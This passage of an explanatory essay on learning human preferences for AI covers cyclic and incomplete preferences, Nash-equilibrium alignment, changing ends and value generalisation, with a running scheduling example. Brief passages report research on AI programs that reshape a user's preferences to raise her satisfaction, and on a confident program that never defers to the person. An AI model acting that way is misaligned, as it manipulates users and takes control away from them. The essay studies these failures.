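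No scores fit all three results. Scores can fit if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle (*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). Here the log odds are ln 2 for each result, so they sum to about 2.1.

If the observer asks about each pair equally often and refits the model, the best fit gives all three activities the same score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores always reproduce each option's average success against the options in the data. Each of Ana's activities wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third of the time against the other, which averages to a half. Only equal scores reproduce that average for all three. The observer therefore reports that Ana doesn't mind what she does, although she has a clear preference in every comparison.

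The inferred ranking also depends on which choices the observer offers. An observer who rarely offers a choice between overtime and practising will get something close to the original prediction, with practising first and overtime last. Munos and colleagues proved that whenever scores can't match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the mix of options in the data.

Scores can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose Ana chooses practising over visiting, visiting over overtime, and practising over overtime, each two times in three. These preferences are transitive, but from the first two rates the model predicts that she will choose practising over overtime 80 per cent of the time. The best fit to all three is about 61 per cent for the first two pairs and 72 per cent for the last, which preserves her ranking but misstates the strength of every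 preference. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits data like these into a linear part, which scores can match, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. A cyclic part makes circular preferences likely, but they occur only when it outweighs the linear part.

A perfect fit does not show that the scores are right either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that choices shaped by a habit of favouring familiar or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The scores then reflect the habit, and the comparisons provide no way to distinguish it from what people would want if they paid attention.

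### One person or several

Amos Tversky produced the classic evidence of cyclic preferences within individuals in 1969. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step slightly raised the chance of winning and cut the prize by 25 cents. Many participants chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked much the same, but chose the better chance between the two extremes. Tversky had selected his eight participants from 18 students because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so his experiment shows that such cycles can happen but doesn't establish how common they are.

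In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers had often tested the wrong condition. The usual one is weak stochastic transitivity. As *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) defines it, if one option beats a second at least half the time, and the second beats a third at least half the time, the first must beat the third at least half the time. Someone who has a perfectly transitive ranking at every moment can break this condition if the ranking varies with their mood. Suppose Ana is in each of these moods a third of the time:

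| Mood | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Practising | Visiting | Overtime |
| Homesick | Visiting | Overtime | Practising |
| Worried about money | Overtime | Practising | Visiting |

She prefers practising to visiting when she is ambitious or worried about money, which is two-thirds of the time. The other two comparisons work the same way, so her preferences form the same cycle that the Bradley–Terry model could not represent.

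Changing moods can produce cyclic choices only up to a limit. No ranking can put practising above visiting, visiting above overtime and overtime above practising, so every mood agrees with at most two of these. The probabilities of the three choices therefore can't add up to more than 2. Ana's add up to exactly 2. If she made each of these choices 75 per cent of the time, they would add up to 2.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues tested limits of this kind in a new experiment with 18 people and found that mixtures of transitive rankings could account for the choices of nearly all of them. Cycles in a person's choices are therefore weak evidence that the person ever has cyclic preferences.

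Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the pooled preferences can be cyclic even when each person's are transitive. Munos and colleagues give an example in which a group of three prefers one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how often this would happen. If every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses is equally likely, about 6 per cent of populations have a cycle. With many responses, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty, at least under the paper's assumptions about how opinions vary. Real people probably agree with one another more than those assumptions imply.

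Comparisons between pairs can't always reveal which rankings are in the mixture. Suppose half of a group ranks practising first, visiting second and overtime third, while the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half the group ranks visiting first, overtime second and practising third, and the rest reverse that, or if everybody tosses a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the types of people in a group, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. The observer could therefore ask Ana to rank all three activities in one sitting. If her moods cause the cycle, she will do it easily, though her answer will be different next week.

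An observer who can tell which mood Ana is in can use ordinary scores again by making her mood part of the state. The same is true of answers pooled from several people if the observer knows who gave which answer. In both cases, as with Maurice's holidays, the cycle arose because the description left something out.

### How common cycles are

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) uses household purchases to compare GARP, which covers chains of purchases, with Samuelson's original condition, which covers only direct conflicts between two baskets. On average, only 7.7 per cent of households' violations depended on intransitivity. According to the paper, transitivity adds nothing to Samuelson's condition when people choose between just two goods, as they did in the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues. The inconsistency in that experiment therefore consisted of direct reversals,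 which could come from carelessness or a change of mood.

Most other recent measurements are of language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had three of them compare long answers to questions, and found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests two causes. The judge may miss small differences that add up, or it may switch criteria when one answer is the most rigorous, another the most vivid and another the richest. Both causes seem to have played some part in the choices of Tversky's gamblers.

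More capable models seem to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models, using questions from Quora. Some of this may reflect weaker models tending to pick the option in a certain position. Without the models that strongly tended to do this, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions, and on a second set of tasks it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

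How often researchers find intransitivity also depends on how strict their test is. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models' choices between gambles against both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of transitive rankings, and found substantial evidence against either in only 11 cases. By contrast, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found violations in nearly every combination of model and task. They used strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. If A beats B and B beats C two-thirds of the time, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the choices fail this test but still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

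Some of the violations Chawla and colleagues found were full cycles. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If a language model chose by a single ranking with independent noise, its true choice probabilities would meet the strong condition, although a limited sample of its choices might not. Chawla and colleagues found that the violations were nearly always larger than sampling alone would explain, and that a mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings on these dilemmas ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models and was 2.6 for pooled human answers. They suggest that a language model is like a parliament of perspectives absorbed from the many people who wrote its training text.

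The method also found almost five rankings in one model's answers about which of two American cities has more people. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so those rankings probably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, and some of the variety in the moral answers may also come from confusion.

Developers can remove cycles from preference data before training on it. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human judgments. Its developers say that cycles are more common on subjective questions. The correction makes sense if a careless judge mixed up two similar answers, but it removes some people's opinions if the cycle came from disagreement between them.

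### Choosing without a reward function

Munos and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use scores. Their program learns the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ separately for every pair, so it can represent Ana's cycle exactly. It can't choose the activity with the highest score, so it needs another way to choose.

They treat the choice as a game. Two players each propose an activity, and each player's payoff is the probability that Ana would prefer their proposal. A player may also use a policy $\pi$ that proposes different activities with different probabilities. The program looks for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

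$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. For Ana's cycle, the equilibrium policy is to propose each activity a third of the time. Against that mixture, practising draws with itself, wins two times in three against visiting, and wins one time in three against overtime, which averages a half. The other two activities also average a half. Always proposing practising is not an equilibrium, because an opponent who proposes overtime wins two times in three. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

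Small changes in the data affect the equilibrium much less than they affect a program that maximises a score. Suppose Ana chooses practising over visiting 70 per cent of the time, and the other comparisons stay the same. Practising now gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a program that maximises the score books it every evening. At 63 per cent, visiting gets the highest score and the program books that every evening instead. The equilibrium moves only a few percentage points. At 70 per cent, it gives practising and visiting 31 per cent each and overtime 38 per cent. Overtime's share rises because it beats practising, which is now a stronger alternative to visiting.

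*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calls the solution the von Neumann winner and traces it to "maximal lotteries" in voting theory, which date from 1965. When a utility function fits people's preferences and the result of each action is certain, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest utility. The paper also cites a proof that no other rule meets two attractive conditions. One is that if two groups would each accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. The other is that adding near-copies of one option doesn't change the other options' chances of being chosen.

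Later work has mostly made the method easier to use. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) trains a single program by having it play against itself, and tests it on cycles made by pooling the differing preferences of groups. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to diffusion models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, bring scores back alongside a separate cyclic part. They prove that an earlier model, which represented preferences as a kind of rotation, can't always represent an option that beats everything in a cycle. If Ana prefers practising at her father's flat to all three of her usual activities, the equilibrium is to book that every time, whatever her preferences among the others. Huang and colleagues report modest gains, such as 1.23 per cent on a standard test of reward models with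 one small language model. These gains may not come from cycles, because scores can fit badly even when preferences are transitive.

It isn't obvious that anybody wants the one-third lottery. Munos and colleagues argue that it suits a population with diverse preferences, since each group's favourite is sometimes chosen. That is reasonable if the program can't tell who is asking. But if Ana's cycle comes from her moods, the lottery matches her mood only one evening in three, while asking her would match it every time. If her preferences really are cyclic, the lottery is just a policy that no rival beats on average, not her goal. An observer can therefore describe and predict Ana's comparisons without assuming transitivity, and can even find a defensible way to act on them, but won't have found anything she is trying to maximise.

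### Neither better nor equally good

The game still requires a probability for every pair, and it treats an even split as a tie. The small-improvement argument, well known in philosophy, gives a reason to doubt that every even split is a tie. Suppose Ana doesn't think an evening with the violin is better or worse than an evening with her father. If the two are equally good, adding £10 to the violin evening should make it better than the evening with her father. If it doesn't, the two weren't equally good, even though neither was better.

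Joseph Raz used this reasoning in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as a test for incomparability. He thought that when two options are incomparable, a person can rationally choose either, and reasons don't settle which, so the person simply chooses. He also thought that refusing some trades is part of having a relationship. A person who would put a price on time with a friend may not understand friendship. If Ana feels this way about her father, she may ignore the £10 because she considers money irrelevant to the decision.

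Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but she thinks they can still be compared. An evening when Ana's father sleeps through the whole visit is clearly worse than a good evening with the violin, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a tiny improvement can't make comparable things incomparable. If the visit gets better in tiny steps until it is a good one, it therefore remains comparable with the violin evening. She calls this relation parity. The definition of "incomparable" used here includes parity, though Chang would reserve the word for cases where no comparison is possible.

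Her argument relies on a long series of tiny steps, and similar series cause trouble with any vague word. For example, taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. John Broome therefore treats such cases as vagueness, in which it is indeterminate whether the visit is better. On all three accounts, a small bonus need not settle the matter, and a single utility function can't represent that, so the dispute makes little difference to an observer. The observer also doesn't have to decide whether music and family are incomparable in value, only that Ana has no preference between them, which a Humean can accept as a fact about her.

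### What forced choices hide

Suppose the observer makes Ana choose every time, and records the following:

- Between the violin and her father, she splits evenly.
- Between the violin with £10 and her father, she still splits evenly.
- Between the violin with £10 and the violin alone, she always takes the £10.

The first two results imply that the £10 is worth nothing to her, but in the third she never turns it down. If the observer fits Bradley–Terry scores to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the visit scores exactly halfway between the violin alone and the violin with £10. The observer concludes that Ana would pay about £5 to see her father instead of practising. If the bonus had been £100 and she had still split evenly, the same calculation would have given £50, so the price depends on the size of the observer's bonus and isn't evidence of what Ana would pay.

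A simple failure to notice small differences doesn't easily explain the pattern, because she notices the £10 whenever the activities are the same. Her choices also satisfy the weak condition of transitivity but violate the strong one. She always chooses the violin with £10 over the violin alone, and she chooses the violin alone and time with her father equally often. Under the strong condition, she should therefore always choose the violin with £10 over time with her father, but she doesn't. Some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore come from forcing people to choose between things they can't rank.

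### Several utility functions

One remedy is to give Ana more than one utility function and say that she prefers $x$ to $y$ only if all of them agree:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_k(x) > u_k(y) \text{ for every } k.$$

For example, she might have one function that reflects her ambitions as a musician and another that reflects her love for her father:

| Option | Music | Father |
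|---|---:|---:|
| Violin | 100 | 0 |
| Father | 0 | 100 |
| Violin with £10 | 101 | 1 |

Both functions rank the violin with £10 above the violin alone, but one ranks her father above both options and the other ranks him below both. If money keeps the same value, both functions will rank the violin above her father only when it comes with more than £1,000. An observer can find that amount by raising the sum offered with the violin until she stops splitting her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, along with utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers.

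An observer can learn several utility functions from people's choices if people may decline to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options when each option scored higher on a different function. From 100 choices among 60 options, their program recovered each function's ranking of the options, but not its exact values.

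They also analyse what happens when a rational person like this has to choose. They assume that she combines her two functions with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which each function favours $x$ over $y$, let $t$ be her average weight on the first, and let $\tau$ measure how much the weight varies. Then, approximately,

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right),$$

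where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and large positive numbers into near certainty. Take the functions in the table, with $t$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0.1. For the violin with £10 against her father, $d_1$ is 101 and $d_2$ is −99, so the fraction is 1/20 and the probability is 52 per cent. For the violin with £10 against the violin alone, both functions favour the money by 1, so the weight makes no difference and she always takes it.

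This formula has the same form as a standard model of someone who makes mistakes, except that the rate of apparent mistakes rises when the two functions conflict. An observer who sees only forced choices will therefore think Ana is error-prone, although she has made no errors.

Benavoli and colleagues consider a program that can either act on its own estimate of what is best or let the person decide. They conclude that if the program is certain of its estimate and thinks the person sometimes makes mistakes, it never gains by letting her decide. Ana could then lose control of her evenings because someone made her answer questions she had no answer to. If she may reply that she can't rank the options, and the program learns several utility functions, deferring to her is never clearly worse than acting alone.

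They conclude that current methods of training on human preferences are flawed from the start. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which assumes that people settle such choices with randomly varying weights. If Ana instead always broke the deadlock by choosing the violin, she would look perfectly consistent, and the observer would wrongly infer that she firmly prefers music. Forced choices are misleading in both cases, but they make her look error-prone only when her weights vary.

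Experiments suggest that many people have incomplete preferences. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) asked people to choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or to leave the decision to chance. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent for at most one value of the known odds. A substantial share of participants left the decision to chance over a range of values, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. But some of them may have done so because they liked randomising.

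In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their answers. About 40 per cent said this at least once, though not often. When people had to choose, their answers contained more inconsistencies and reversals, which fits Benavoli and colleagues' account. These experiments used gambles for modest sums, and people may well find it harder to rank a career against a parent.

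### Ends that change while someone is learning them

An observer who thinks that Ana's ends are changing could rely only on her recent choices. These are more likely to reflect her current ends, but there may be too few of them to show what those ends are. If her ends changed completely every evening, the observer would have only one choice for each set of ends and could infer almost nothing. To learn from her past choices, the observer has to assume something about how quickly her ends change, or what changes them.

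We can often describe a change of ends as a change in circumstances. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should do this wherever they can. Their examples included people who come to like good music more as they hear more of it. On their account, such people always wanted musical enjoyment, and experience has made them better at getting it from a concert. In Ana's case, this means treating her years of practice as part of the state and leaving her reward function unchanged. This description may predict her behaviour just as well, but it affects how we judge a program that has changed what she likes.

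Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let a person's reward function vary over time and let the machine's actions influence it. Suppose Ana's scheduling program can book either practising or overtime for ten evenings. At first, practising has a reward of 3 and overtime a reward of 1. After two evenings of overtime she comes to love the quiet office, and from then on overtime has a reward of 6 and practising a reward of 0. The total depends on which version of Ana does the judging:

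| Who judges | Ten evenings of practising | Ten evenings of overtime |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana as she is each evening | 30 | 50 |
| Ana as she was at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 30 | 60 |

A program that maximises Ana's satisfaction at the time will change her into someone who loves overtime, and so will one that maximises her approval at the end. Both can do this even if they infer her preferences correctly every evening. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers who assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward this kind of influence.

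Judging everything by Ana's original preferences would prevent it, but would also rule out changes that people welcome. When Ana took up the violin at twelve, she may have preferred television, and she came to love playing only after practising. The same table describes this change if we replace overtime with the violin and practising with television, so an observer who had inferred every figure correctly would still not know which change to encourage. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences change, and find that each either encourages influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious about change.

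## Predicting preferences about things a person has never chosen

Even if Ana's ends never changed, her diary would cover only a small part of what she cares about. It records three activities, but not whether she would want a robot companion for her father or how much she would mind a flood that closed the railway for a year. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. The problem would remain even if the observer had interpreted every choice in the diary correctly.

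### From known values to unknown ones

De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He infers this from things the cousin presumably values, such as health, and from what scorpions do to people, not from the cousin's behaviour, which he has never observed.

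Inverse reinforcement learning explains an action as a means to something the person values. De Font-Reaulx points out that one valued thing can also be a means to another, as exercise is for Hume's man who wants to stay healthy, and he wants programs to reason about these connections too. In his example, a woman called Miriam doesn't want flu and believes that vaccination helps to prevent it. An observer who knows this can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get the jab, while one who sees her get the jab can infer that she doesn't want flu.

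His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and the $x_i$ are other outcomes that it makes more or less likely. The impact on $x$ is the expected value if $o$ happens minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the person's own probabilities. His expression for this simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]\,\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big].$$

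Suppose Miriam values flu at −100 and its absence at 0, and believes vaccination would cut her chance of catching it from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The impact is −0.06 × −100 = 6. If she values the resulting sore arm at −1, vaccination is worth 5 to her. If she knew she was already immune, the impact would be zero and vaccination would be worth −1.

The formula needs a small correction to work for longer chains. Suppose one outcome matters only because it is necessary and sufficient for another, which is worth 1. The first outcome has a value of 1, but by the same formula its absence has a value of −1. The difference is 2, so anything necessary and sufficient for the first outcome gets a value of 2, and the value doubles with each further link. Setting the value of every absence to zero prevents this, as long as the sum includes only direct effects.

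### What a utility function leaves out

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked these inferences because they represent people's values as utility functions. A utility function can show that Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and being free of flu to having it, but not that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, an observer who knows her reason will expect her to lose interest in it, but one who knows only her utility function will have no grounds to stop predicting that she'll choose it.

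This complaint is fair when applied to a bare list of scores, but less so when applied to a utility function combined with a person's beliefs. Suppose the function scores complete outcomes: 0 for neither jab nor flu, −1 for the jab alone, −100 for flu alone and −101 for both. These four numbers and Miriam's probabilities together imply that the jab is worth 5 to her, and that it would be worth −1 if it didn't work. Standard IRL also separates the reward for a state or action from the value of what it leads to, although behaviour may not reveal which is which.

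Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that preference learning can entirely lose the distinction between means and ends. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she prefers ice cream and wants to be healthy. The proof concerns people who compare single steps by everything they expect to follow, and a program designed on the assumption that they compare only the immediate rewards. With enough data, the program's scores match the long-run value of each state, up to a constant, so it treats means as ends.

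In the simplest case, an agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a slightly unpleasant stage, and must then wait a long time before trying again. The learned scores make the unpleasant stage attractive, and a program that maximises them stays there forever, which is the worst possible result. A scheduling program that made this mistake with Ana might book overtime every evening and never buy the violin she was saving for.

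### What the observer must already know

The formula uses Miriam's own probabilities. If she believed that vaccination would raise her chance of flu from 10 to 15 per cent, the impact would be −5 and the jab would be worth −6 to her, however good the vaccine was. The observer therefore has to know her beliefs or be able to assume they are true. Working backwards from the jab to her values is harder, because an impact of 6 could mean that she values flu at −100 and expects the vaccine to cut her risk by six percentage points, or that she values flu at −200 and expects a cut of three.

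Ana may also have no beliefs about something unfamiliar. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. But Ana's judgment of a robot companion might depend on whether she first learned of it from an advertisement or from a nurse. If so, the observer has no single valuation to predict.

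The formula also doesn't determine how much one final end is worth compared with another. Suppose Ana has the same attitude to flu as Miriam, but her appointment is the day before a violin exam. She thinks a sore arm would cut her chance of passing from 80 to 70 per cent. If passing is worth 30 to her, the jab is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and she should keep the appointment. If passing is worth 80, the jab is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and she should cancel. An observer who knows only that she wants to pass and doesn't want flu can't tell which she will do. Her past choices between health and music might reveal the ratio, if she has made any and still weighs the two the same way.

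The formula doesn't help predict the intrinsic value of something new, either. A scorpion is an easy case because people mind it mostly for what it might do to them. Nobody can work out from Ana's other ends whether she will enjoy a composer she has never heard. De Font-Reaulx mentions that Spotify predicts what music he will like from what he and other people have listened to. He offers this as a limited success for statistics, but the predictions concern intrinsic value, the part of the formula that means-end reasoning can't supply.

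A Humean can accept all of this, even though de Font-Reaulx describes human values as having a rational structure, because de Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts and the structure he has in mind is a means-end ordering. Using the numbers also requires a consistent ordering, but the formula works whether or not reason supports Miriam's dislike of flu.

### How well people predict one another

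De Font-Reaulx's main evidence is that people can predict what others would want, even in unfamiliar situations. But nearly everyone agrees about scorpions, so correctly predicting what Macron's cousin would want shows little understanding of the cousin in particular. Medical researchers have studied harder cases, in which a surrogate (a relative or someone else close to a patient) predicts which treatments the patient would choose.

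In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four decisions that might follow a stroke. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. They did best, at 96 per cent, when the choice was between a drug and no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted this choice, so surrogates paired with random patients would still have been right about 95 per cent of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It was 0.18 for the drug decision and −0.02 for a decision about joining a clinical trial, on which patients were much more divided.

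*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that treatment decisions often depend on how the patient would weigh risks, benefits and outcomes against one another. Surrogates probably know that the patient wants to live and doesn't want to suffer, but they seem not to know how much of one the patient would trade for the other. The formula doesn't include this either. Talking with the patient may help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss their values, and another in which they predicted better if they had already discussed the patient's preferences.

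### Whether statistics could do as well

De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons for doubting that statistical methods can solve the problem in general. Many situations are so personal that other people's choices are a poor guide, and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedents. The second reason assumes that the data consist of past choices. People have also written a lot about catastrophes that never happened and why they would be terrible, and a language model can learn from that. A statistical model might learn the structure this way, so his distinction between statistics and structure is less sharp than it looks.

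There is some evidence that language models' own preferences can have a means-end ordering. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. One starting situation might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good outcome, and the other a 20 per cent chance. In some cases the models rated the starting situations roughly as if they valued them for the outcomes they led to, and more capable models fit this pattern better. But a model whose own preferences are ordered this way may still be bad at inferring a user's preferences.

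Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models can infer the value behind someone's choices. They give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. The researchers showed nine language models between 5 and 40 choices in which a value and a superficial feature always went together, such as harm avoidance and formal language. They then separated the two and asked the models which option the same user would pick.

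On average, the models followed the value 30 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50 per cent. Showing them more choices made almost no difference. Telling them to generalise from the value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

These results are less damning than they seem. The value and the feature explained the earlier choices equally well, so the choices alone didn't make either answer correct. To prefer the value, a model would have had to assume beforehand that people care more about harm than about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't report how often people make that inference from the same choices. Their human participants learned the user's value first, then predicted the matching option 91 per cent of the time. The models also did well when told which values the options expressed. The models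 dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Researchers have proposed both kinds of prediction in medicine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a Patient Preference Predictor, proposed by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, which would use surveys to find correlations between patients' characteristics and the treatments they want. A later proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the writing contains evidence about the decision, people can read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the model can at best predict what is typical of the population. The first half of this objection is inadequate if the evidence is indirect, because the program de Font-Reaulx wants would work out what a known value implies for a new case. But according to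 *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

### Reasons that are not means

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think means-end relations are only part of the structure behind people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, often using "thick" concepts, such as honesty or health, which both describe something and evaluate it. They propose modelling decisions in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide.

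Suppose a company offers Ana a robot companion for her father. In the first stage, she judges the robot separately by each concept that matters to her. Giving it to him would be kind, because he is lonely, but perhaps dishonest, because he might take it for a person. In the second stage, she decides how much kindness and honesty count in this situation, or finds that she can't rank them. In the third, she acts on whatever ranking she has, which may be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't go through all three stages every time, since many choices are habits.

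Ana may object to the dishonesty for its own sake, whatever it leads to. De Font-Reaulx could include this in $r(o)$, the value of the outcome for its own sake, but his formula doesn't show how to work out $r(o)$ for a robot she has never seen. Her concept of honesty provides a way, because she can apply it to new cases. By using such concepts, the model can predict some intrinsic values that means-end reasoning can't. It is less helpful with trade-offs. It handles them in a separate stage and lets them vary with context, but an observer still needs evidence of how Ana makes them.

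Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an observer could in principle infer the evaluations from decisions, but that decisions alone may contain too little information. They suggest taking the rough meanings of evaluative concepts from language models and building them into a more structured model of human thought. The observer would then need to know which things Ana applies each concept to, and ideally how she explains her compromises. They report no experiment on the three-stage model.

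*ValuePilot* (2025) tested something similar. Participants scored six values, and a program used the scores to predict how they would rank possible actions in 11 scenarios. The program's predictions matched the participants' rankings better than those of the language models tested. This suggests asking people about their values can help predict their preferences, but a fixed set of six scores leaves out most of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to model, including trade-offs that change with the situation.

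Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for "thick models of value", a broad class of models that record what justifies a value and how it relates to other values. They observe that someone may value honesty because it enables trust, family as part of a flourishing life, and health in order to be there for their children. A ranking of outcomes contains none of these connections, and the one between family and a flourishing life isn't causal.

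One account of how values improve draws partly on the philosopher Charles Taylor. It holds that a new value can improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, as judged by the person who holds them. For instance, Ana might believe that a good daughter obeys her father, then give up that idea because it leaves out his need for company. A preference model would record the change in her choices but not her reason for it.

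The most developed example they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, which collects values through interviews conducted by a language model. The interviewer records what people attend to when they choose, and leaves out slogans and things they want only as a means. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection said they would pay attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and these judgments form a graph.

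In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is evidence that people accept the method, but not that it predicts their choices in new cases. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". A more direct test would be to interview people about their values, predict choices they hadn't yet faced, and check whether the predictions were better than those based on past choices alone.

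The rules about what to record may also make predictions worse. Miriam's wish to be vaccinated wouldn't count as a value in these interviews, because it is only a means, though an observer could infer it from her beliefs and her dislike of flu. Spite is more of a problem, because Edelman and colleagues want models to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values from tastes, fads and addictions. A model limited to legitimate values would make bad predictions about the woman who visits her father to frighten him.

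## Serving the ends people have or the ends they have reason to have

A scheduling program may need to account for that woman's spite to predict when she will visit her father, but that doesn't mean it should book the visits. Sparks and Wright distinguish interpreting people's objectives from assisting people. They think it may be reasonable to give a person complete authority over how a machine interprets their objectives, but not over how it helps.

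### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the best-known proposal for a machine that serves people's own ends. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behaviour. Russell thinks that designers can almost never write down everything people want, and that a capable machine pursuing an incomplete list could do great damage.

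Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game, played by a person and a machine. The person knows her reward function, while the machine has only a probability for each candidate, and both players receive her reward. The machine's own final end, which its designers gave it, is always to do well by the person, so it doesn't take over her wants. For example, it can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee without wanting coffee itself.

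In ordinary IRL the person acts as if nobody were learning from her, but in an assistance game she may do better by teaching the machine what she values. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the machine, she would make two paperclips, and a machine with no other evidence would then make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the machine infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

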